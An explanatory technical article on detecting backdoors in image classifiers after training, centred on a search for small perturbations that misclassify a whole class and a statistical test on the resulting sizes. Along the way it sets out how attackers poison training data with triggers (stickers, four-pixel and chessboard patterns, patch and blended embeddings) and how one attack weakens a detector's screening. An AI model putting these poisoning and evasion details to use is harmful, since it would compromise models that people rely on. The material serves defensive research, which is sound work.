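# Detecting backdoors in trained classifiers by searching for perturbations that misclassify a whole class, and why the search needs clean data

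## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender check after training?

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. An image classifier with a backdoor assigns ordinary pictures to the right classes, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the classifier assigns it to a class the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant the rule through data poisoning, which means adding doctored images to the training set so that the model learns the rule during ordinary training. Post-training detection means trying to determine whether a finished model has a backdoor without seeing its training images.

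In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor. They trained networks to recognise US traffic signs, but added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled those pictures "speed limit". The networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

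Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, started in 2020. They do not find the lack of sightings very reassuring, because attackers plainly have an opportunity. Large image collections often consist of links to many web domains. Some of those domains expire, and whoever buys one can replace the pictures that developers continue to download from it.

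### How poisoned images plant the rule

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include automobiles and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used it to build backdoors for testing their detector in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020), and one of their attacks makes a good running example.

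The attacker first picks a source class, whose images they want misclassified, and a target class, the label they want those images to get. Here the pair (s, t) is (automobile, truck). The trigger makes one colour channel somewhat stronger or weaker in each of four randomly chosen pixels. The attacker copies 1,000 automobile images from the training set, adds the trigger to each copy, labels the copies "truck" and puts them in with the 50,000 originals. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that carries the trigger, is then just under 2%. The share within the truck class is about 17%, since that class now has 5,000 real trucks and 1,000 altered automobiles.

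Each of those 1,000 cars is now in the training set twice, once unaltered and labeled "automobile", and once with four changed pixels and labeled "truck". Training pushes the network to get both labels right. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so the network learns to treat those four pixels as evidence for "truck" that outweighs everything else in the picture. The attacker only needs to supply some of the training images, and doesn't need access to the network or the training code.

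Xiang and colleagues added the trigger to the 1,000 automobile images in the test set and measured the fraction that the network classified as trucks. This fraction, called the attack success rate, averaged 97.8% over 25 networks, each with its own randomly drawn trigger.

The same backdoored networks classified 91.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 91.5% for networks trained on clean data. The gap is about 20 images in 10,000, and accuracy varied by roughly 0.3 percentage points between training runs, so a buyer who measures 91.3% on a single model can't tell from that whether it has a backdoor. None of the 10,000 test images contains the trigger, so the hidden rule never applies. Gu and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits, where the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell.

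The attacker wants the classifier to stay accurate, because a loss of accuracy could make it useless to its owner and could also reveal the attack (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, 2019). Cruder poisoning, which aims to make a model bad at everything, usually does show up in the standard performance figures, according to the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

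A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a test image altered slightly to fool a normal model. An adversarial attacker leaves the model unchanged and usually computes a separate alteration for each image, using knowledge of the model or a similar one. A backdoor attacker changes the model itself so that a single trigger works on nearly every image of the source class.

An attack can also have several source classes. When Xiang and colleagues used 100 images from each of the nine classes other than the target, the success rate was 99.0%. Even when the attack had a single source class, the trigger in many of the networks also caused images from other classes to be misclassified as "truck", which the researchers call collateral damage.

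### Ways of embedding a trigger

A trigger's embedding is how it is added to an image. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) lists three common types. In the formulas, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the trigger.

**Additive.** The attacker adds a fixed pattern of changes $v$ to the pixel values:

$$\tilde{x} = [x + v]_c$$

The brackets with the subscript $c$ stand for clipping, which moves any out-of-range value back into the valid range. The four-pixel trigger is of this type. Its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 0.6, or about 0.3 for each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person can find it by looking closely. Xiang and colleagues also tried a chessboard pattern that raises every other pixel by about 0.005, little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This pattern is invisible to people but still worked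 97.4% of the time. They chose both strengths as an attacker would, by trying a range and keeping a small value that succeeded reliably.

**Patch.** The attacker pastes an object $u$ over part of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the object goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the attacker places a tennis ball in a photograph of a chihuahua, and the photograph then gets the label Abyssinian, a cat breed. The ball is in plain view but looks innocent. Varying the object's position during training helps the attacker. When a visible trigger always sat in the same corner during training, moving it by one row or column at test time severely weakened the attack.

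**Blended.** The attacker mixes the pattern into the image so that both show through:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u$$

The blending factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 gives a faint, watermark-like trigger. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the patch formula again.

Besides these three, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers triggers that slightly warp the whole image and triggers that a second network generates separately for each image. This variety is a problem for the defender because a detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger usually has to assume a type of embedding. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) warn in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that such a detector may fail if the attacker used a different type.

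### Three points at which to defend

A defender can act before or during training, after training, or while the model is in use. The defender has different evidence at each stage, so most methods designed for one stage cannot run at another.

| Stage | What the defender holds | What the defender wants to know | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | The whole training set, including any poisoned images, and usually control of training | Which images carry a trigger | Remove them and train on the rest |
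| After training | The finished model and a few clean images | Whether the model has a backdoor, and between which classes | Use, discard or repair the model |
| In use | The model and the images that arrive | Whether this image carries a trigger | Reject the image, raise an alarm, look into who sent it |

Before training ends, the defender still has the doctored images but must find them among the rest of the training data. A common method is to train a network on the suspect data and then examine its internal activations. Among the images labeled "truck", the doctored cars should produce a different pattern of activations from the real trucks. Recent work still assumes that the defender has a lot of access and control. For example, *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images, assumes full access to the training data, a free choice of model and training procedure, and a small set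 of clean reference images.

Once the classifier is in use, a defender can check incoming images for triggers, but has to wait for the attacker to send one. One family of methods overlays each image with many clean ones and compares the resulting predictions, which should vary for a normal image but tend to stay on the target class if the image contains a trigger. This check may catch the person exploiting the backdoor, which inspecting the model beforehand cannot do.

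### The defender who has only the model

After training, the defender cannot examine the doctored images and has not yet seen the trigger in use. Any evidence of a backdoor is therefore in the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Many people who use a classifier cannot inspect its training data. Yang and colleagues mention a government agency that buys a model with no right to see the data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis consider the user of a phone app, who never sees the data behind the app's classifier, and the owner of an old system whose training data is missing. TrojAI concentrated on detection after training because many organisations take their models from vendors or open repositories. Adapting a bought model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy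 was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. The accuracy of a network that had never been backdoored fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis assume that the defender has full access to the classifier and can therefore compute how its output responds to a change in any pixel. The defender also has a clean set, which is a small set of labelled images from every class that are free of triggers and independent of the training set. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the clean set held 1,000 images, 100 per class. They do not consider access to a clean set a strong assumption. For example, if the seller trained the classifier on one database of dog breeds, the buyer can use another.

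The defender has no training set and no information about what the trigger looks like, which classes it connects or whether it exists at all. The defender also has no model known to be clean for comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender who had one could use that model instead. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis acknowledge that retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor, but a clean set of this size is generally too small for that, and the defender may not have the computing power.

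Assumptions about what the defender has vary between papers. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) concerns models that locate objects in a scene, and its defender also receives a model from an untrusted third party along with a few clean samples. This defender does not need the model's weights but does need to know how often each class occurred in the training data, which the third party may not disclose.

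Running the clean images through the model only reproduces the accuracy figure, and there are too many possible triggers to guess. Even if the defender knew that the trigger changed one colour channel in each of four pixels, there would be about 60 trillion combinations of position, channel and direction, without counting different strengths. The detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis therefore uses the model to search for a small change to the images that makes it classify most clean images of one class as another.

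If the defender finds nothing suspicious, they put the model to use. If they find an attack, one recommendation is to discard the model and get a new one from a more trustworthy source. That is reasonable advice for a small classifier with several suppliers. Reese and colleagues found that it was often impractical for a large and costly model, which is why TrojAI took up model repair in its later years.

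According to Wang and colleagues, a repair must return images with the trigger to their true class without greatly reducing accuracy on clean images. One approach uses the detector's estimate of the trigger. The defender adds it to clean images of automobiles, keeps the label "automobile" and trains the model a little further, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and "truck". This requires enough clean images, which the post-training defender may well not have. Reese and colleagues caution that even when a repair appears to work, the defender cannot be certain that nothing is left of the backdoor, and they consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

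A defender who has no replacement for a flagged classifier can also keep using it selectively, as Xiang, Miller and colleagues suggest in their paper on visible triggers. If the detector has identified the target class, predictions of any other class may still be trustworthy. In the running example, the owner would keep using the classifier and double-check only the images it labels as trucks. This depends on the detector identifying the right class, so a detector that reports only whether a backdoor exists is much less useful to this defender.

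## How does the detector search for a suspicious pair of classes?

The detector of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call PT-RED, runs a separate search for each ordered pair of classes (s, t). Each search looks for one small change that makes the classifier label most of class s as class t. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, counting (automobile, truck) and (truck, automobile) separately. The detector reports a backdoor between two classes if a statistical test shows that their pair needs a much smaller change than the rest.

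Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion because it works backwards from the model to an estimate of the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that it takes a lot of computation but was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

### Why a small common change is suspicious

The idea comes from work on unpoisoned networks. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would change a network's answer on almost any photograph. They tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Patterns with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed the labels of 82% to 90% of the validation images. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an average photograph has a norm of about 50,000, so the pattern's norm is about 4% of the photograph's, and the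 pattern is hard to see.

A much smaller change is enough to fool the network on a single image. According to the paper, a random change needs a norm of about 20,000 to do this. A random change has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest change that works, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. These networks take images of about 150,000 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is close to 390 and the smallest change for a single image has a norm of around 50. By this rough calculation, a change that has to work on most images is some 40 times as large as one made for a single image.

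Xiang and colleagues concluded that in an unpoisoned network, any single change that moves most of class s into class t must be fairly large. But in a poisoned network, the attacker's trigger is a small change that moves nearly every automobile into "truck", so a search over that pair should be able to find the trigger or something like it.

The ImageNet result supports this only in part. Even the universal patterns were nearly invisible, so "large" must mean large compared with what other pairs need. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also accepted any wrong label, whereas the detector needs one particular label, which should be harder. Their patterns sent most photographs to a few "dominant labels", which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of image space. Some classes may therefore be easier to reach than others even in a clean network.

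Xiang and colleagues tested this more directly by training 25 networks with the chessboard trigger at an L2 norm of 1.2, six times the strength the attack needed. The search returned chessboard patterns with a norm of only about 0.10 for the backdoor, and changes with an average norm of 1.24 for class pairs without a backdoor. The attacker's trigger was thus about as large as the changes for clean pairs, so its size would not have looked unusual. The detector still caught all 25 networks, because each also responded to a much fainter copy of its trigger. At the normal trigger strength, the detector had caught 23 of 25.

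A visible trigger, such as a tennis ball, changes the pixels so much that the premise no longer holds, so detecting it requires a different search.

### The problem to solve

Let $v$ be the common change, an array with one number for every pixel and colour channel. Let $\mathcal{D}_s$ be the defender's clean images of class s, and $|\mathcal{D}_s|$ the number of them. For each pair, the detector should solve

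$$\text{minimise } d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\mathbf{1}\big(f([x+v]_c)=t\big)\ \ge\ \pi$$

Here $f$ is the network's decision, and the clipping brackets are the same as in the formula for additive triggers. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the images that $v$ moves into class $t$. Dividing this count by the number of images gives the group misclassification fraction, which must reach the target fraction $\pi$. For example, with 100 clean images of automobiles and $\pi = 0.8$, the change must make the network classify at least 80 of them as trucks.

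The size $d(v)$ can be the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, or a measure based on the L2 norm. Xiang and colleagues mostly used the L2 norm.

No formula gives the solution directly. The usual way to search over thousands of numbers at once (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image) is gradient descent, which calculates how a quantity would respond to a tiny change in each number and then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that helps. This fails here because the constraint contains a count. A tiny change to a pixel usually flips no decisions, so the count's gradient is zero. When an automobile does cross into "truck", the fraction jumps by 0.01, but between jumps the count doesn't show whether the other images are getting closer to the boundary.

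The detector therefore uses a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to improve when the count does:

$$J_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s} p\big(t \mid [x+v]_c\big)$$

In this formula, $p(t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class t. $J_{st}$ is the negative of this probability averaged over the images, so it falls as the average truck probability rises. If a change raises one automobile's truck probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the count stays the same, but $J_{st}$ decreases, and the search can follow that decrease.

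Xiang and colleagues point out that ordinary training uses the same method. Developers want a classifier that makes few errors, but they can't differentiate the number of errors, so they minimise a smooth function instead. The detector's search is similar to training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and only $v$ changes.

### The algorithm, line by line

For one pair (s, t), the search runs as follows.

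1. Set $v$ to zero. Compute $\rho$, the fraction of the clean images of class s that the network already classifies as t.
2. If $\rho$ has reached $\pi$, stop and return $v$. Otherwise continue.
3. Compute the gradient of $J_{st}$ and take a step downhill: $v \leftarrow v - \delta\,\nabla J_{st}(v)$, where $\delta$ is the step size.
4. Add the new $v$ to each clean image, clip the results, run them through the network and recompute $\rho$. Go back to line 2.

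The gradient in line 3 is an average over all the clean images of the class. If brightening a pixel makes one automobile more truck-like and another less so, the two effects largely cancel, but effects that are in the same direction for nearly every image add up. A trigger has this consistent effect because the attacker trained the network to respond to it on any automobile.

The search keeps $v$ small only by starting at zero and stopping as soon as it has moved enough images, so the result satisfies the constraint but may be larger than the true minimum. Xiang and colleagues accept this. An explicit limit on its size would have required choosing a weight for size against misclassification, probably through another search. They only need $v$ to be far smaller for the poisoned pair than for the others, and an overestimate that affects every pair does little harm to that comparison.

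In practice, the detector also sets an upper bound on the size of $v$ and abandons the search if $v$ reaches it. If $\pi$ is too close to 1, there may be no reasonable change that meets the target, even for the pair with the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 tests with $\pi = 0.8$, no search reached the bound.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a defender has 100 clean images of automobiles and runs the search on a poisoned network for two pairs of classes, automobile to truck and automobile to frog. The attacker has planted a backdoor for the first pair but not the second. The target fraction is 0.8. All the numbers in this table are made up.

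| Step | Size of $v$ | Automobiles classified as trucks | Automobiles classified as frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 42 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.18 | 83 (stop) | 1 |
| 200 | 0.48 | | 11 |
| 350 | 0.84 | | 41 |
| 500 | 1.20 | | 81 (stop) |

The two searches produce different patterns, but in this example each step adds about 0.0024 to the size of either pattern. The search for trucks stops at a size of 0.18 and the search for frogs at 1.20, nearly seven times as large. The detector would run 88 more searches and pass all 90 sizes to the statistical test.

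The step size also matters. In this example, if the steps were 100 times as long, each adding 0.24, the truck search would overshoot and stop after one step at 0.24. The frog search would take five steps and still stop at 1.20, so the ratio would drop from nearly seven to five. With steps of 1.20, both searches would stop after one step at the same size, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. Very short steps avoid this problem but make the search slow.

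Xiang and colleagues recommend a line search, which means trying several step lengths and using one that works. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), which describes a version of the detector that needs less computation, instead divides the gradient by its length, so that every step has the same L2 norm however steep the slope is. That norm is 0.0001, so a change of size 0.10 takes at least 1,000 steps.

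### Why the target fraction hardly matters

A defender has to pick $\pi$ without knowing whether there is an attack, let alone how often it succeeds. Xiang and colleagues suggest thinking of $\pi$ as the lowest success rate at which one would call a backdoor attack successful. They mostly used 0.8, but used 0.9 in the L-RED tests.

To see how much the choice of $\pi$ mattered, they ran the detector with values from 0.4 to 0.9 on the 25 networks with four-pixel triggers. It caught at least 20 of the 25 at every setting and did somewhat better at higher ones. They also plotted the misclassified fraction against perturbation size for all 90 pairs in one of these networks. The curve for the backdoor pair rose steeply and stood well apart from the rest. Changing $\pi$ only changes the height at which one reads off the sizes, and the backdoor pair had the smallest size over a wide range of heights.

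The same is true of the invented example. With a target of 0.4, the truck search would stop at a perturbation size of 0.12 and the frog search at 0.84. Both sizes are smaller than before, but the frog size is still seven times the truck size.

Extreme values of $\pi$ are riskier. At $\pi = 1$, a single image that is hard to misclassify can determine the result, and even the real trigger may miss the target, since the attacker's four-pixel triggers failed on some test images. With a very low target, the search would mostly measure the few images that were already close to the boundary.

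### Other objectives for the search

The mean probability is one of several possible surrogates. It is inefficient because an automobile that the network already classifies as a truck still affects the gradient. Xiang and colleagues tried leaving such images out of the average, so that each step depends only on the images not yet classified as trucks. They also tried using only the images that the network classified correctly before the perturbation, because a careful attacker might have built the attack from such images.

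With four-pixel triggers, the original surrogate and the first alternative each detected 23 of 25 backdoored networks, and the second alternative detected 24. All three performed equally well on the chessboard attacks, and none raised a false alarm on the 25 clean networks. A difference of one network in 25 is too small to favour any of them. The similar results suggest that the method doesn't depend on a particular choice of surrogate.

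Later versions use the logarithm of the probability. L-RED maximises the mean of $\log p(t \mid \cdot)$, and Yang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is the same quantity with a minus sign. The choice between $p$ and $\log p$ affects how quickly the search starts. The network computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of $p$ with respect to the score for class t is $p(1-p)$, while the slope of $\log p$ is $1-p$. For an automobile with a truck probability of 0.001, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. A search on the plain probability can therefore start very slowly unless the step size compensates. A drawback of the logarithm is that it gives the most weight to the images furthest from the target class, although a target fraction of 0.8 lets the search succeed without misclassifying a fifth of the images.

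Yang and colleagues also add a second term:

$$J_{st}(v) = \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+v),t\big) + \lambda\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_s} C_t(x+v)$$

The first sum is the cross-entropy loss. The penalty $C_t$ measures how closely the changed image resembles real images of class t in the network's internal features, counting only those the network normally uses to recognise that class. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the tests. The reasoning is that without a backdoor, the only way to make the network classify an automobile as a frog is to add some frog-like features to the image, which increases the penalty. A trigger produces the target label without those features, so the penalty should affect it much less.

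In tests on CIFAR-10, each with ten networks and five runs per network, the penalty raised the share of clean networks that the detector correctly cleared from 62% to 72%. For a faint blended patch with one source class, the detection rate rose from 90% to 98%. For an ordinary pasted patch, it rose only from 10% to 12%, which is unsurprising because the search assumes an additive trigger.

#### Classes that the network already confuses

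Some pairs have a head start. If the network already classifies 10 of 100 clean cats as dogs, the search begins at a fraction of 0.10, and the change it needs may be small for reasons unrelated to an attack. Xiang and colleagues offer an optional correction that uses the record of the search itself. At each step $\tau$, the search has produced a size $d(v^{(\tau)})$ and a fraction $\rho^{(\tau)}$. They fit a curve through these points and look for the extra size $d_0$ that best fits a curve starting from zero:

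$$\min_{d_0,\,a_1,\dots,a_M}\ \sum_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\big(d(v^{(\tau)})+d_0\big)^m-\rho^{(\tau)}\Big]^2$$

The inner sum is a polynomial with no constant term, so it passes through the origin. $d_0$ is an estimate of how large a perturbation would have produced the initial confusion. The detector adds $d_0$ to the final size, which makes (cat, dog) look less suspicious. Pairs whose starting fraction is zero need no correction.

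With the correction at $M = 3$, the detector caught 24 of the 25 four-pixel attacks instead of 23, and the results for the other groups did not change. Other values of $M$ gave similar results. CIFAR-10 was not a hard test of the correction, since the uncorrected version raised no false alarms there either. The authors also acknowledge that two classes can be very similar even though the network seldom confuses them. The correction does not help with such a pair, because the initial fraction is close to zero.

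### What the search costs

Most of the running time goes into back-propagation, the backward pass through the network that produces the gradient. Xiang and colleagues count $2N$ back-propagations per step, where $N$ is the number of clean images per class. If a search takes $T$ steps and there are $K$ classes, the whole scan needs

$$2NT\,K(K-1)$$

back-propagations. Doubling the number of clean images or steps doubles the cost, but doubling the number of classes roughly quadruples it.

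On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class, a scan took an average of 698 seconds, or about 7.8 seconds per pair, on a rented machine with an NVIDIA Tesla M60 processor. The table applies this rate to larger numbers of classes, and its third column assumes 100 steps per search.

| Classes | Searches | Back-propagations | Time at 7.8 seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.8 million | 12 minutes |
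| 100 | 9,900 | 198 million | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 20 billion | 90 days |

The last two times are low estimates, because classifiers with more classes tend to be larger networks and often take larger images. Xiang and colleagues say the class-pair search takes several days for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same image size as CIFAR-10. The searches are independent, so a defender with 100 processors could run them in parallel and cut the time by a factor of about 100.

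Neural Cleanse, another early method of trigger inversion, searches once per target class, so it runs $K$ searches instead of $K(K-1)$. But each search uses the clean images of all the other classes, $(K-1)N$ of them, so the total is again $2NTK(K-1)$ if the number of steps is the same. On the networks with four-pixel triggers, Neural Cleanse was slower, at 912 seconds. Xiang and colleagues explain that it is usually harder to find one change that moves nine classes at once, so the search takes more steps.

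Scanning time still matters on newer hardware. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a detector for classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector scanned 50 classes in under an hour on an NVIDIA A100, while Neural Cleanse took six hours and a third method, Pixel-Backdoor, took eight.

### Cheaper searches

L-RED makes the search affordable mainly by using fewer clean images. It runs one search per target class and pools the images of all the other classes, as Neural Cleanse does, but it gives each possible source class a weight $w_s$ and adjusts the weights as it goes. If $q_{st}$ is the fraction of class s that the current change moves into class t, the search stops when the weighted average

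$$Q_t = \sum_{s\ne t} w_s\,q_{st}$$

reaches $\pi$. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal. After each step, the algorithm resets them in proportion to $\exp(q_{st}/\tau_t)$, where $\tau_t = -\log Q_t$. (The paper writes $T$ for this quantity, which is unrelated to the number of steps.) Early on, when $Q_t$ is about 0.1, $\tau_t$ is 2.3, and a class whose fraction is 0.5 ahead of another gets only about 1.2 times the weight. When $Q_t$ reaches 0.8, $\tau_t$ is down to 0.22, and the same lead is worth more than nine times the weight.

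The algorithm shifts the weight gradually because a class with no backdoor can easily rank first in the first few steps. If that class got all the weight at once, the rest of the search would cover only a clean pair, and the resulting perturbation would be too large to raise suspicion. With more steps, the true source class should overtake it.

With eight clean images per class on CIFAR-10, L-RED took about as long as the class-pair search, as expected, because L-RED's 10 searches with 72 images each and the class-pair method's 90 searches with 8 images each both total 720. L-RED detected all 60 attacked networks with no false alarms on 10 clean ones, while the class-pair search, which needs more images per class, detected only 29 and wrongly flagged 3 clean networks. With two images per class, L-RED still detected 56 of the 60, with one false alarm, in about a quarter to a third of the time.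 On CIFAR-100, it needed only one image per class and finished in under three hours, but this test covered one attacked network and one clean one, so it is better evidence of speed than of reliability.

Another way to save time is to stop working on pairs that look unpromising. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* because searching every pair took too long. Neural Cleanse could not scan every pair in a TrojAI model with 23 classes in 15 hours. They also could not complete the search on ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, which needed about two weeks per model.

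The simplest shortcut is to run every search for a few steps and keep only the pairs with the smallest triggers. Its accuracy averaged only 58% over four rounds of TrojAI models. After a brief warm-up, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of the poisoned models that Shen and colleagues examined.

Their own method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pair of classes corresponds to a machine, and each play is a short round of optimisation that tries to shrink that pair's trigger. The algorithm usually picks the pair with the best record so far, judged by how small its trigger is and how fast it has been shrinking. In 30% of rounds it picks a pair at random, so a true backdoor can still be found even if its trigger shrinks slowly at first.

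With nearly a million pairs, even a warm-up takes too much computation, so the detector first screens the pairs quickly. It keeps a pair (s, t) only if the network's score for t is among the top quarter of classes on at least 90% of the clean images of s. A backdoored pair such as (automobile, truck) should pass because the poisoned training images still show an automobile underneath the trigger. The network should therefore learn some connection between automobiles in general and the label "truck", which raises the truck score a little even on clean automobiles. Screening requires only the network's scores on clean images, with no optimisation.

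This, together with a check that also runs each promising search in the opposite direction, cut the scan of an ImageNet model to about 4,000 seconds. The scan correctly classified all 13 models in that test, six with a backdoor between specific classes and seven without. These searches were for patches, so the times don't directly apply to the class-pair detector's additive search.

An attacker can also try to evade the screening. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an extra penalty that lowered the target class's score on clean images of the source classes. Detection fell from 100% to 70% at one setting and to 40% at a stronger one, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% and 65.5% respectively. This attack requires control over training, which someone who can only add images to the training set doesn't have.

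## How are the perturbation sizes turned into a yes or no?

For a network with ten classes, the search produces 90 sizes, one for each ordered pair of classes. The detector has to decide whether the smallest is too small for an unpoisoned network. A fixed cut-off would not work, because typical sizes vary with the images and the network, and the defender has no clean network to measure. Xiang and colleagues instead use the other pairs to estimate a null distribution, which is the spread of sizes to expect from pairs without a backdoor. They then calculate how unlikely the smallest size would be under that distribution.

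### The test, step by step

1. Replace each size with its reciprocal, $r_{st} = 1/d(v_{st})$.
2. Set aside the nine largest reciprocals.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to the other 81.
4. Take the largest of all 90 reciprocals, $r_{\max}$, and calculate the probability $p$ that 90 values from the fitted distribution would include one at least that large.
5. If $p$ is below a threshold $\theta$, usually 0.05, report a backdoor between the two classes of that pair.

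Suspicious pairs have unusually small perturbation sizes, which crowd together near zero because a size cannot be negative. Taking reciprocals turns these sizes into large values, which have no upper limit. In the invented example, the sizes 0.18 and 1.20 become 5.56 and 0.83.

The number nine comes from the assumption that any attack has a single target class. Such an attack has at most $K-1 = 9$ source classes, so it can distort at most nine of the 90 values. An attacker who chose only automobiles as the source class can still distort several values, because collateral damage often makes other classes easy to push into "truck" as well. The detector sets aside all nine without knowing whether any comes from an attack.

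A Gamma distribution suits positive quantities with a long right tail. Xiang and colleagues note that an exponential or inverse Gaussian distribution would also work.

If $G(r)$ is the fitted probability that one clean pair has a reciprocal of at most $r$, then the probability that all $K(K-1)$ pairs stay at or below $r_{\max}$ is $G(r_{\max})$ multiplied by itself that many times. So

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

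Suppose $G(r_{\max}) = 0.999$, which means that only one clean pair in 1,000 would look this extreme. With 90 pairs, $p = 1 - 0.999^{90} \approx 0.086$, and the detector raises no alarm. If $G(r_{\max}) = 0.9999$ instead, $p$ is about 0.009 and the detector raises an alarm. The threshold for an alarm is a value so extreme that only about one clean pair in 1,750 would reach it.

More classes make the test stricter for each pair. In a network with 100 classes and 9,900 pairs, a value that a given pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing gives $p \approx 0.63$, since at least one of the pairs is likely to produce such a value by chance.

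The formula treats the 90 values as independent draws from one distribution. This is a simplification, because a clean class with very distinctive features may be easy to reach from every other class. The fit also extrapolates from only 81 values to a one-in-1,750 event, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

### Why the fit must allow for the missing values

Fitting the Gamma distribution to all 90 reciprocals would be the simplest approach, but it detected far fewer attacks than the usual test when Xiang and colleagues tried it. The detection rate fell from 0.92 to 0.48 for the four-pixel attacks, from 0.92 to 0.44 for the chessboard attacks with one source class, and from 1.00 to 0.52 for those with nine. The attack's large reciprocals had stretched the tail of the fitted distribution, so those reciprocals no longer looked unusual.

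Setting aside the nine largest values solves this problem but creates another. If the network is clean, those nine are simply the upper tail of the distribution. An ordinary fit to the remaining 81 would not account for the missing tail, so the largest value would look suspicious even though the network is clean.

As a rough calculation, suppose the reciprocals of a clean network's perturbation sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The lowest 90% of them have a mean of about 0.74. A detector that fitted an ordinary exponential distribution to these would raise an alarm at about 5.6. The largest of 90 clean values exceeds 5.6 about 29% of the time, so the false-alarm rate would be about 29% instead of the intended 5%.

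The detector therefore fits the 81 values as a truncated sample. Let $r_{\min}$ be the smallest of the nine values it set aside. It chooses the Gamma parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{81} \log \frac{g(r_i)}{G(r_{\min})}$$

where $g$ is the Gamma density. Dividing by $G(r_{\min})$ gives the density of a value already known to lie below the cut. The fit then makes no claim that the region above the cut is empty, and the same parameters define the whole distribution, including the part of the tail that the detector did not use.

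In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), the same researchers leave values out by target class instead of by size. For each class $c$, they set aside the nine reciprocals of pairs that end in $c$, fit the null distribution to the other 81, and calculate $p_c = 1 - G_c(r_{c,\max})^{9}$. They then test whether the smallest of the ten results is too small to be likely by chance. If it is 0.003, the chance of seeing one that low among ten is $1 - 0.997^{10}$, or about 3%, which is low enough to raise an alarm. Because the 81 values are not chosen by size, the fit needs no truncation, but the method still assumes a single target class.

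### How the threshold behaves

For clean networks, $p$ should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms on 5% of them. The table shows how many of the 25 networks in each group the main version of the detector flagged.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Four-pixel attack | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
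| 0.01 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 23 | 25 | 0 |

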